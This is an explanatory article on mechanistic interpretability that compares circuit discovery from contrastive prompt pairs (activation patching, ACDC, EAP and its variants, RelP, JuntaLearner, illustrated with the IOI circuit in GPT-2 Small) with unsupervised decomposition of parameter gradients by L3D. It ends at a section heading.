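# Finding Circuits in Neural Networks: Contrastive Input Pairs Compared with Unsupervised Decomposition of Gradients

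## What is a circuit, and what counts as supervision in finding one?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs. Researchers take a trained network, usually a language model, and try to work out which of its parts do what. Training, rather than a human designer, sets the network's millions or billions of parameters, so no one knows in advance what they do. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out one behaviour, such as closing a bracket or picking the right pronoun.

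Researchers look for circuits in two ways. Some choose a behaviour, build pairs of inputs that differ only in whether they elicit it, and score each part of the network by its role in the difference. Others collect gradients (lists of rates of change, explained below) over ordinary data, without choosing a behaviour in advance, and decompose them into a small set of recurring directions. Researchers usually call the first method "supervised" and the second "unsupervised". These labels need some care, as does the word "circuit", which means something different in each method.

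### Inside a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer contains two kinds of component, attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which take the residual stream as input and add their output back to it. An attention head moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens so far and adds a weighted mix of information from them. An MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately. The stream at any depth therefore equals the starting vectors plus the outputs of all earlier components. Barez, Wu and colleagues stress this property in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) because it lets researchers ask what each component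 contributed. At the end, the model turns the last vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and converts these scores into probabilities.

A model's activations are the numbers it computes on a particular input. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training fixed, and they stay the same for every input. Most of the difference between the two approaches follows from this distinction.

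### A circuit as a set of components

The output of one component in a model feeds into later ones, so the model can be drawn as a graph, with components as nodes and the paths between them as edges. A circuit, in the more common meaning, is a piece of that graph. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for work on circuits, defines it as "the subgraph causally responsible for a specific behavior".

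The textbook example of a circuit involves two attention heads. A small transformer given the sequence A B C A B predicts C, because C followed B earlier in the sequence. In Barez and colleagues' explanation, a "previous-token head" in an early layer gives each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of C records that B preceded it. At the final B, an "induction head" in a later layer attends mostly to that position and raises the score of its token, C. Neither head can do this alone. The circuit consists of the two heads and the connection between them, which are enough to produce this behaviour in a two-layer model with no MLP layers.

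The nodes can be features, meaning representations of particular concepts, as well as heads. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the term "circuit" originally referred to connections between features, and researchers later extended it to connections between the outputs of whole components. The same paper warns that the circuit found depends on how researchers draw the graph, which variables they intervene on, and how they measure faithfulness (how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour). *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a "soft circuit", which gives every edge a number instead of classifying it as in or out.

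### A circuit as a direction in the weights

The other meaning starts from the parameters. A model's weights, written as one long list, are a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. For the small four-layer language model that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), this space has 67 million dimensions. A direction in this space is another list of the same length, giving an amount to move each weight. A step of size δ in direction v changes the weights from W to W + δv.

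A direction in a model's parameter space counts as a subnetwork if moving the parameters along it changes the model's outputs on some inputs and hardly changes them on others. For example, a direction might change what the model predicts after the word "Thank" without affecting its other predictions in English. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) uses "circuit" in this sense and presents L3D, a method that searches for such directions.

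One reason to look at a network's weights is that activations pass through its mechanisms but are not the mechanisms themselves, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). Work on activations is useful because it lets a researcher ask of a given input "what fired and what did it do?", as *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) puts it, but it does not yet provide a standard way to split the model itself into reusable parts. However, *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) points out that a weight matrix can generally be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone do not determine which of the resulting pieces the model uses on real inputs. Some data is therefore needed, and a gradient decomposition brings it in through the gradients.

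The two kinds of circuit don't correspond exactly. Attention heads often do several unrelated jobs, so a subgraph that includes a head includes all of those jobs, whereas a direction can pick out part of the head's weights. A direction can also span several heads, as Bushnaq and colleagues found was typical of the pieces into which their method split attention layers. A set of components is much easier to test, though, because a researcher can switch off a head, or swap in its activation from another input, and see what changes. There is no equally obvious way to switch off a direction. Chrisman and colleagues completely turned off a computation in their simplest toy model by moving far enough along a direction, but they warn that this is less straightforward when the outputs depend on the weights in more complicated ways.

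They also admit that the definition is unsettled. For example, a network might contain "scaffolding" that supports every output. This scaffolding would fail the requirement that a subnetwork matter on only some inputs, but whether it should count as a circuit depends partly on what one wants circuits for.

### Two kinds of gradient

The two approaches use different gradients. A gradient lists, for each of many quantities, how fast some output number would rise if that quantity rose a little.

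For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary". A suitable output number, or metric, is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

- The gradient with respect to activations answers questions like this: if this head's output shifted slightly on this prompt, how much would Mary's lead over John grow?
- The gradient with respect to parameters answers a different one: if this weight in the head were slightly larger, how much would the model's output on this prompt change?

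A network with one weight shows how the gradient with respect to an activation differs from the gradient with respect to a weight. Let the output be w × h, with a weight w of 2 and an activation h of 3. Raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, so the gradient with respect to the activation is 2, the value of the weight. Raising the weight by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, so the gradient with respect to the weight is 3, the value of the activation. If the activation is zero, the weight's gradient is also zero, because changing the weight no longer changes the output on that input. Parameter gradients therefore carry information about which weights the model is using on a given input.

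An activation gradient, by contrast, measures only how sensitive the output is to a component. Attribution patching estimates how much the component matters in a comparison between two inputs by multiplying that sensitivity by the change in the component's activation between them.

The two approaches also take gradients of different quantities. The search with pairs uses a metric that somebody picked for the behaviour, like Mary's lead over John. L3D uses a general measure of the distance between the model's output on one sample and some reference output, with no behaviour in mind. Both approaches are limited because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while people usually want to make claims about large ones, such as removing a head altogether. Chrisman and colleagues call it "somewhat surprising" that local approximations work as well as they do, and they leave open whether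 this holds for every circuit.

### Some terms from the mathematics

A few more terms recur in both literatures.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the sum, over every possible next word, of the word's probability under the first distribution times the logarithm of the ratio of its first probability to its second. Identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero. A model that puts 90% on "Mary" and 10% on "John" has a KL divergence of about 0.37 (using natural logarithms) from a reference that puts 50% on each.

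A matrix has low rank if it can be built from a few simple patterns. In the simplest case, a rank-one matrix, every entry is the product of one number from a column list and one from a row list, so 2,000 numbers determine all million entries of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. Low rank matters here partly because it saves memory, since a full-size direction takes as much memory as the model itself. It also arises naturally. At a single token position, the gradient for a weight matrix is exactly rank one because it is the product of the matrix's input and the sensitivity of the result to the matrix's output.

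Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the best rank-k approximation of the matrix.

The directions that SVD finds are always at right angles to each other, so there cannot be more of them than the data has dimensions. This is a serious restriction if the superposition hypothesis is right. According to this hypothesis, a network represents many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis because, although it predicts single neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, such neurons can arise for other reasons too.

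Sparse dictionary learning is the standard response. It learns a large "dictionary" of directions, possibly more than there are dimensions, such that a few of them are enough to rebuild any single example. Most work applies it to activations, while L3D applies the same idea to parameter gradients.

### What a person supplies

In circuit discovery, a person supervises the search by choosing the inputs, what to contrast them with, and the number that measures the behaviour. This differs from supervision in ordinary machine learning, where a person labels pictures as "cat" or "dog", for example, and the system learns to reproduce the labels. Nobody labels the components in circuit discovery, and the correct labels are known only for toy models that researchers built themselves.

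The usual procedure for finding circuits starts with picking a task and a dataset. Sharkey and colleagues class this step as "concept-based", because the task is whatever the researchers take it to be. Even if an algorithm does every later step, it works within that human definition.

How much a person supplies varies a good deal. They may provide any of the following:

- Prompts that exercise the behaviour, such as a few dozen sentences like the one about Mary and John.
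- A metric, such as the difference between the scores of the right and the wrong name.
- Matched counterfactuals, one for each prompt, that remove the feature of interest and keep everything else. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. It is possible to do without these and compare against zero or an average activation.
- Labels for the results, after the search is over. A person reads the inputs on which a part matters most and writes down what it seems to do, or gives a language model that job.

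Standard attribution patching requires the user to supply prompts, a metric and counterfactuals. Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, present a method that needs no training and no "manually-crafted examples". This removes some of the supervision, but less than that description suggests. Their account of circuit discovery still begins with a task, a dataset and a metric, and they tested the method on three standard tasks that other people had already built. The user also has to decide which part of an activation is likely to matter for the task, often by taking its deviation from the average over some chosen set of inputs. Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for an axis separating positive from negative propositions by requiring the probabilities to be consistent, is also only partly unsupervised. Sharkey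 and colleagues count it as more unsupervised than ordinary methods of its kind, but note that it still needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

L3D needs much less supervision. It pairs samples at random and needs no prompts for a behaviour, no task metric and no counterfactuals. Someone still chooses the training data, the measure of divergence, the part of the model to decompose and the number of directions to look for, so "unsupervised" means only that no one has named a behaviour in advance. Chrisman and colleagues suggest that L3D could also take "supervised signals", with curated pairs that isolate a behaviour replacing the random ones. The same method should then search for that behaviour's circuit. If that works, contrastive pairs and gradient decomposition are separate choices that can be combined.

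### Which should come first?

Sharkey and colleagues divide the field in much the same way. In some methods, researchers start with a human concept and look for the components that correspond to it. In others, they break the network into components and then investigate what role each one plays.

The case for decomposing first is that networks may not work the way people expect. A small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) did it with a Fourier transform, a strategy researchers understood only in retrospect. It would have been hard to design a test for it in advance, and a search for named concepts is limited to the concepts people choose beforehand.

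A decomposition may not contain the part that a person needs. Sharkey and colleagues cite work on sparse autoencoders, the most common tool for sparse dictionary learning, which found that those trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked a good direction for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted data had one. No one had specified refusal as a target in either case, but the choice of data still determined whether the direction appeared. This suggests that people can influence the result even when they don't name the behaviour in advance.

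Should a person name the behaviour first and then find its circuit, or decompose the network first and name the parts afterwards?

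## How does a pair of inputs pick out a circuit?

A researcher who starts with a named behaviour has to find a way to measure it. Much of the work on contrastive pairs developed from the sentence about Mary and John. The task, called indirect object identification (IOI), is to predict the name that occurs only once.

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 Small does this. GPT-2 Small is a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the repeated name's. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, or odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

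The other sentence in the pair leaves out the information that the behaviour depends on. Replacing the second "John" with a third name, for example, gives "When Mary and John went to the shop, Alex gave a drink to". No name is repeated, so little in the sentence favours Mary over John, and the logit difference should be close to zero. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of this kind. Wang and colleagues instead replaced all the names with three random, unrelated ones, which also removes the repetition and keeps the grammar.

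### Why shared machinery drops out

The model does most of the same computation on both sentences. In each case, it has to recognize that the text is English, that someone is giving something away, and that a person's name is likely to come after "to". The pair is meant to separate this shared computation from the part that picks Mary over John.

All the methods below score a component by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on the other and measuring the effect, or by estimating that effect. If the component has the same activation on both prompts, the replacement changes nothing, so the component scores zero however much the model relies on it.

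With the Alex pair, some components are certain to score zero. GPT-2 only attends backwards, so every activation before the word "Alex" is identical in the two runs. Wang and colleagues' circuit includes previous-token heads, which act at the word after the first "John". They do the same thing there on both prompts, so the Alex pair can't be used to detect this role. Wang and colleagues' pairs can, because they change the first two names as well. A circuit can therefore leave out a component that the model uses, because the pair didn't vary what that component does.

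Andersen and colleagues ran into this problem when they pruned heads based on how much their activations differed between the two prompts. This kept task-specific heads that ordinary pruning removed, but some circuits also depended on heads whose activations barely differed. They therefore searched all the heads kept by either method.

### Activation patching

Activation patching makes the exchange directly. Write L for the metric, h for a component's activation on the clean prompt and h′ for its activation on the corrupted one. The effect of the component is

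effect = L(clean prompt, with h replaced by h′) − L(clean prompt).

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the metric.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored one and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Repeat over many pairs and average the change in the metric.

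If patching a head lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 2.5, the head accounts for about one unit of the model's preference for Mary, at least while the rest of the model works normally. Steps 1 and 2 take one forward pass each, but step 3 takes a separate pass for every component. That is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, but much less so for the tens of thousands of connections between its components.

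Patching also works in the other direction, starting from the corrupted prompt and restoring one clean activation. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) treat the first direction ("noising") as a test of whether a component is necessary and the second ("denoising") as a test of whether it is sufficient. The two tests can give very different results, as an example below shows.

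Some researchers overwrite activations with zeros instead. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average value of earlier ones. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with three names from the same template. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps the grammatical information.

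### The 26-head circuit

To find the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used a refinement called path patching. It changes a head's output only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits, and holds the other heads at their clean values so the effect can't travel through them. They worked backwards from the logits, first finding the heads that affected them directly, then the heads that affected those, and so on. They also examined where each head attended and what it wrote.

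The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. "S" stands for the subject, which is the repeated name.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal that the name has already occurred |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and signal the same repetition |
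| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the sentence, pick up this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At the end, lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly idle; take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The model therefore arrives at Mary by elimination. It detects that the name John is repeated, suppresses attention to it, and copies the remaining name.

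Some of these roles are well supported. When Wang and colleagues simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five predictions more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They also built input pairs to test what the S-inhibition heads pass on. One kind of pair changed the names but kept their positions, and another swapped the positions of Mary and the first John. Patching in S-inhibition outputs from the first kind lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45, while the second kind lowered it to −0.99, so the model preferred John. The heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name was, and to a lesser extent which name it was.

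The circuit also led to a prediction that, if the model relies on detecting repeats, repeating Mary as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle made the model rank John above Mary 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this without the circuit.

When the researchers knocked out every attention head outside the circuit, the logit difference stayed at 87% of its original value. They left the MLP layers in place, though, and the model could no longer do the task when they knocked out every MLP after the first layer.

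Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to collapse when they knocked out all three name movers, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads took over. The researchers picked the eight strongest backup heads, using a cutoff they call arbitrary.

Later researchers have checked automatic methods against this circuit. It is a useful reference because people studied its heads individually, but an automatic method that disagrees with it isn't necessarily wrong.

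### ACDC: removing connections one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching experiments. A person still sets up the task and decides how finely to draw the graph. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), then removes connections from the full graph G until a small subgraph H remains.

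It starts with H equal to G and works from the output back to the input. At each connection it overwrites the signal with the one from the corrupted prompt, on top of all the removals so far, and measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It removes the connection for good if

KL(G ‖ H without the connection) − KL(G ‖ H) < τ,

where τ is a threshold that the user picks. A larger τ gives a smaller circuit.

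The best-known result comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. These connections covered all five types of component in the earlier circuit.

ACDC is less reliable than this suggests, and it needs a forward pass for every connection it tests. On two small transformers that researchers had compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it patched with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched with zeros. On IOI, it missed the negative name movers when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference as the metric, as expected, since removing a head that works against the right answer improves the score. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads, but only at very small thresholds.

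### EAP: estimating every patch at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces the thousands of separate runs with a gradient. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, use the formula for attribution patching:

estimated effect = (h′ − h) · ∂L/∂h, with the slope measured on the clean prompt.

Suppose a head's activation is a single number, 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The estimated effect of patching is then (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1. Real activations are vectors, so the multiplication becomes a dot product.

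For a connection from component u to component v, the change is measured at u's output and the slope at v's input. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give all the changes, and one backward pass gives all the slopes, which is enough to score every connection in the model on that pair. Syed and colleagues average the scores over pairs, take absolute values and keep the top k connections.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks for which people had already found circuits, measuring how well each method separated the connections in those circuits from the rest. EAP did best on two tasks and ACDC with KL divergence on the third. They also claim that the computation ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of components. That looks like a mistake, since ACDC tests each connection once and the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components,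 though EAP still needs far less computation.

EAP performed this well even though its estimates of activation patching's effects were inaccurate. On a task about completing Python documentation, the estimated and real effects were only weakly related (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects. For the worst outliers, the metric rose steeply at first as the researchers moved the activation from its clean value towards its corrupted one, then levelled off, which a slope measured at the start doesn't capture. Running ACDC on the connections that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone.

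EAP can use the logit difference as its metric, but not KL divergence from the original output. Before any patching, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, where its gradient is also zero, so every connection would score zero.

### EAP-IG: averaging the slope

EAP-IG (the letters stand for "integrated gradients") measures the slope at several points between the two inputs and averages it. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), the developers of the CircuitKIT toolkit, give the score of a connection from u to v as

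score = (xᵤ − xᵤ′) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂xᵥ, measured at xᵥ′ + (k/m)(xᵥ − xᵥ′) for k = 1, …, m.

Here x is an activation on the clean prompt, x′ is the same activation on the corrupted prompt, and m is the number of points. The sign is reversed from the one above, so a positive score now means the connection helps.

This can help when the metric stops rising. Suppose L = min(h, 1), with h = 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, but EAP estimates no effect because the slope at h = 3 is zero. Between h = 0 and h = 3, the slope is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 afterwards, so its average is 1/3. Multiplying this by the change in h, which is 3, gives the correct drop of 1.

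Each point requires a forward and a backward pass, so EAP-IG needs about m times as much computation as EAP. EAP-GP, a variant that bends the path to avoid regions where the slope vanishes, needs roughly twice as much as EAP-IG. All of these methods produce a ranking, and the user still has to decide where to cut it off. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) applies EAP and its integrated-gradient variant to a model that isn't a transformer, and describes a binary search for the smallest set of connections that reaches a desired value of the metric.

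### Where scores for single components go wrong

Suppose two heads, with outputs a and b, can each supply the answer, and the stronger one determines the result, so the metric is max(a, b). On the clean prompt a = 1 and b = 0.9, and on the corrupted prompt both are 0. Patching both heads lowers the metric from 1 to 0. The table gives the effect size each method assigns to each head.

| Method | a | b |
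|---|---|---|
| Activation patching, corrupting one head at a time | 0.1 | 0 |
| Activation patching, restoring one head at a time | 1 | 0.9 |
| EAP | 1 | 0 |
| EAP-IG | 1 | 0 |

Redundancy is one of two separate problems here. If a researcher corrupts head a alone, the metric only falls to 0.9 because head b is still there. If the researcher corrupts b alone, the metric doesn't change. The individual effects add up to 0.1, although the two heads together account for the whole behaviour. These effects are exact, so measuring more accurately wouldn't help.

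The other problem is first-order error, which comes from treating a curve as a straight line. At the clean prompt, a is the larger number, so the metric rises one for one with a and doesn't respond to b. EAP extends that slope down to zero and estimates the effect of a as 1, ten times its real individual effect. The estimate leaves out the fact that the metric depends on b instead once a falls below 0.9.

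Averaging doesn't help here, because a is larger than b at every point after the start of the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0.9), so the slope is the same all the way. EAP-IG's scores add up to the total change of 1, a property called completeness, but the split between the heads is still misleading.

Restoring one head at a time does find both, but it fails in the opposite case, where the behaviour needs both heads. If the metric is min(a, b), restoring either head alone leaves the metric unchanged, while corrupting either one destroys the behaviour.

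ACDC partly solves this problem, because it tests each removal with the earlier removals still in place. Applied to this metric with a threshold of 0.05, it removes b and keeps a. With a threshold of 0.2, if it tests a first, it removes a and keeps b. It always keeps exactly one of the two heads, but which one depends on the threshold and the order of testing.

A circuit that contains only component a reproduces the model's output perfectly but leaves out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues proposed a test for this, which removes the same components from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two behave alike. They call this property completeness, though it is different from the completeness of EAP-IG's scores described above. When a is removed, this circuit gives 0 and the full model gives 0.9, so the circuit fails. Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit passed when they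 removed random sets of heads or all the heads that share a role. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets whose removal produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, which is 87% of the original logit difference.

### RelP: a better substitute for the slope

Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, August 2025) deals with the approximation error by replacing the slope in EAP's formula with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Like EAP, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

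In practice, RelP treats some parts of the network as constants during the backward pass. For example, transformers rescale the residual stream before each component uses it, by a factor that depends on the stream itself. An ordinary gradient includes the effect of a tiny change on that factor, which may not predict the effect of a large change well. RelP holds the factor fixed. For the nonlinear functions inside MLP layers, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the local slope.

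Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. Their corrupted prompts swapped the two names, so that the right answer changed from Mary to John. They then measured how closely the estimates followed real activation patching. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement up to scale. Four of the eight models show the range (in each cell, ordinary attribution patching comes first and RelP second):

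| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP came closer to real patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models, the exception being attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The improvement for MLP outputs is large in the GPT-2 models. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, RelP still correlates only moderately with real patching, which is unfortunate because people most need an approximation that takes little compute when they study large models.

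In a second experiment, on matching verbs to singular and plural subjects, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with 10 steps, using a fraction of the compute.

RelP doesn't address redundancy, since it is meant to reproduce the results of patching one component at a time. A perfect version would give a score of 0.1 to a and 0 to b in the max(a, b) example.

### Scoring sets of components

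*Slaying the Hydra*, from October 2026, addresses redundancy. The title refers to the "Hydra effect", in which a researcher disables one part of a model and other parts compensate.

The method patches several components together, as the max(a, b) example requires, and stops backups from reacting. Suppose that head b outputs 0 while a works but 0.9 when a outputs 0, and that the metric is a + b. Patching a then lowers the metric only from 1 to 0.9. If the researcher holds b at its clean value of 0, patching a lowers the metric to 0, and a gets full credit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call components held in this way "witnesses". Holding b fixed wouldn't help with max(a, b), because there b is already active before a is patched.

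In the IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave the backup name movers a higher score (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). Averaging over different choices of witnesses reversed the order, with 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so the researchers built JuntaLearner, a method that learns which ones to test. Each head has an adjustable number that controls how likely it is to enter a set. At each step, the algorithm draws several sets, patches each one on the same prompt pairs, and adjusts the numbers to favour sets that damage the behaviour more. The sets start large, to catch effects that only appear when several heads fail together, and then shrink, to separate the heads that matter from those that were only drawn alongside them. The algorithm ranks all the heads using the gradients recorded along the way.

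Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in each of three models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B). They measured how much of the behaviour a circuit preserved on its own, how much removing it destroyed, and how much of that damage was specific to the task, giving extra weight to small circuits. With one fixed configuration per model, JuntaLearner averaged 0.65 for removal and 0.59 for preservation. Patching heads one at a time and ranking them by signed score averaged 0.64 and 0.59, so accounting for interactions made almost no difference on average. Choosing the best configuration for each task raised JuntaLearner's scores to 0.67 and 0.61, but picking the best of many runs inflates any method's scores.

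The advantage over gradient estimates was larger. EAP scored 0.56 for removal and EAP-IG scored 0.51, even though Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their toolkit. Both figures come from ranking heads by signed score. When the researchers ranked by absolute value, as Syed and colleagues had done, EAP's score fell to 0.39, probably because this ranking puts heads that work against the right answer near the top, and removing those heads strengthens the behaviour.

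The evidence for the two ideas behind the method is also uneven. In all three models, starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better predicted scores than training on single heads throughout. Holding all the eligible witnesses fixed made every score worse in GPT-2 Small and Llama. In Qwen3 it made the damage more specific to the task but lowered the other two scores. So although holding witnesses fixed returned the name movers to the top of the ranking in the IOI example, it didn't generally lead to better circuits, even in the same model.

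JuntaLearner's clearest practical advantage is its speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B. On the slowest task, it took 14 to 16 minutes, while patching every head separately took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than separate patching, whose running time grows with the number of heads.

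## How can gradients be decomposed into subnetworks without labels?

Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D), by Chrisman and colleagues, computes a parameter gradient for each sample in an ordinary dataset, then looks for a small set of directions from which it can rebuild all of these gradients. Unlike patching, it doesn't need anyone to name a behaviour first. The "loss landscape" is how a loss changes with the weights, and "local" means that L3D measures its slope only at the model's current weights.

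### Most weight changes make no difference to a given input

L3D is based on the hypothesis that a trained model contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them on any one input. If so, most directions in parameter space belong to subnetworks that the model isn't using on that input, so moving the parameters along those directions doesn't change the output.

Some of the support for this comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many settings of the weights give the same results. For example, in a network that computes w₁ × w₂ × x, doubling w₁ and halving w₂ doesn't change the output. Large networks have many such free directions, in which the weights can change without affecting the output, and training tends to settle where there are a lot of them. Chrisman and colleagues apply this idea to parts of the dataset. Any direction that is free for the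 whole dataset is also free for each part of it, but a small part probably has extra free directions because fewer outputs have to stay the same.

A model with two weights shows how gradients can separate computations without labels. Its output is (w₁x₁, w₂x₂), and both weights equal 1. The input (1, 0) gives the output (1, 0). If the reference output is (0, 0.5) and the divergence is the squared error, the gradient with respect to the weights is (2, 0). The second outputs also differ, but w₂ gets a gradient of zero because changing it has no effect on the output while x₂ is zero. For the input (0, 1) and the reference (0.5, 0), the gradient is (0, 2). Each gradient is nonzero only for the weight that its input uses.

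In this example each subnetwork is a single weight. In a real network, each computation uses many weights and each weight contributes to many computations, so L3D has to learn the directions.

### The algorithm

L3D trains two maps. The first, V_in, turns a gradient into a short list of coefficients, one for each subnetwork. The second, V_out, turns the coefficients back into a gradient. If the model has n weights and the user asks for m subnetworks, V_in is an m-by-n matrix and V_out is an n-by-m matrix whose columns are the subnetworks. The model's weights stay at their trained values, W₀.

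Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of samples. For each sample x, pick another one at random and use the model's output on it as the reference output, y.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence D between the two outputs: g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), y), measured at W = W₀. Here f(x, W) is the model's output on x with weights W, and y is a fixed list of numbers.
3. Convert the gradient into coefficients: c = V_in g.
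4. Keep the largest coefficients in the batch, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. Call the result c′.
5. Rebuild the gradient: ĝ = V_out c′.
6. Compute the error, ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖, and adjust both maps to reduce it. Then rescale each column of V_out to length 1.

The bars stand for a vector's length, so an error of 40% means that the part of the gradient L3D failed to rebuild is 0.4 times as long as the whole gradient.

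Step 4 makes the directions specialize. In the example with two weights, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild every gradient perfectly, and so do the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1) once rescaled. Rebuilding (2, 0) takes two coefficients with the diagonals but only one with the first pair, so L3D selects the first pair if it can keep only one coefficient per sample.

The user sets k, the fraction of coefficients to keep. Chrisman and colleagues used 0.1 in all their experiments. With a batch of 32 samples and 5 subnetworks, L3D then keeps 16 of the 160 coefficients. The limit applies to the whole batch, so one sample can use three subnetworks and another none.

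L3D does not require the subnetworks to add up to the original model. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* points out that L3D reconstructs gradients, whereas related methods reconstruct the weights. The sign of a subnetwork is also arbitrary, because v and −v work equally well with opposite coefficients. A researcher therefore has to try a step along v to find out whether it strengthens or weakens a computation.

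After training, the researcher can measure how much subnetwork v_k matters for a sample. This is the size of its coefficient, averaged over many reference outputs:

impact of v_k on x = average over y of | (row k of V_in) · ∇_W D(f(x, W), y) |

### Why compare with a random sample?

The divergence compares each output with a reference. The reference can't be the sample's own output, because the gradient would then be zero, as it is when EAP uses KL divergence. Chrisman and colleagues considered three alternatives.

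One option was a uniform output, which gives every possible answer the same value. This doesn't reflect what the model's outputs normally look like, and they thought it would favour subnetworks that push outputs to unusually high or low values. Another was the average output, which depends on the data but can be unlike anything the model produces. If half the outputs are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which never occurs.

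They chose the output of another random sample as the reference, which is always something the model really produces. The same sample gives a different gradient with each reference, and this noise could slow training, but they had no trouble with it in practice. In early prototypes, all three options gave reasonable results on toy models, but they didn't compare the options rigorously.

The formula for squared error shows what the reference does:

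g = 2 × Σ (f_o(x) − y_o) × ∇_W f_o(x), summed over the outputs o.

Each output has its own parameter gradient, ∇_W f_o(x), which depends only on x. The reference weights each gradient by how far that output is from its reference value. A random reference therefore gives weight to whichever outputs happen to differ between the two samples. Over many draws, L3D samples the ways the output on x could move towards other outputs that the model produces.

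### Making the directions smaller

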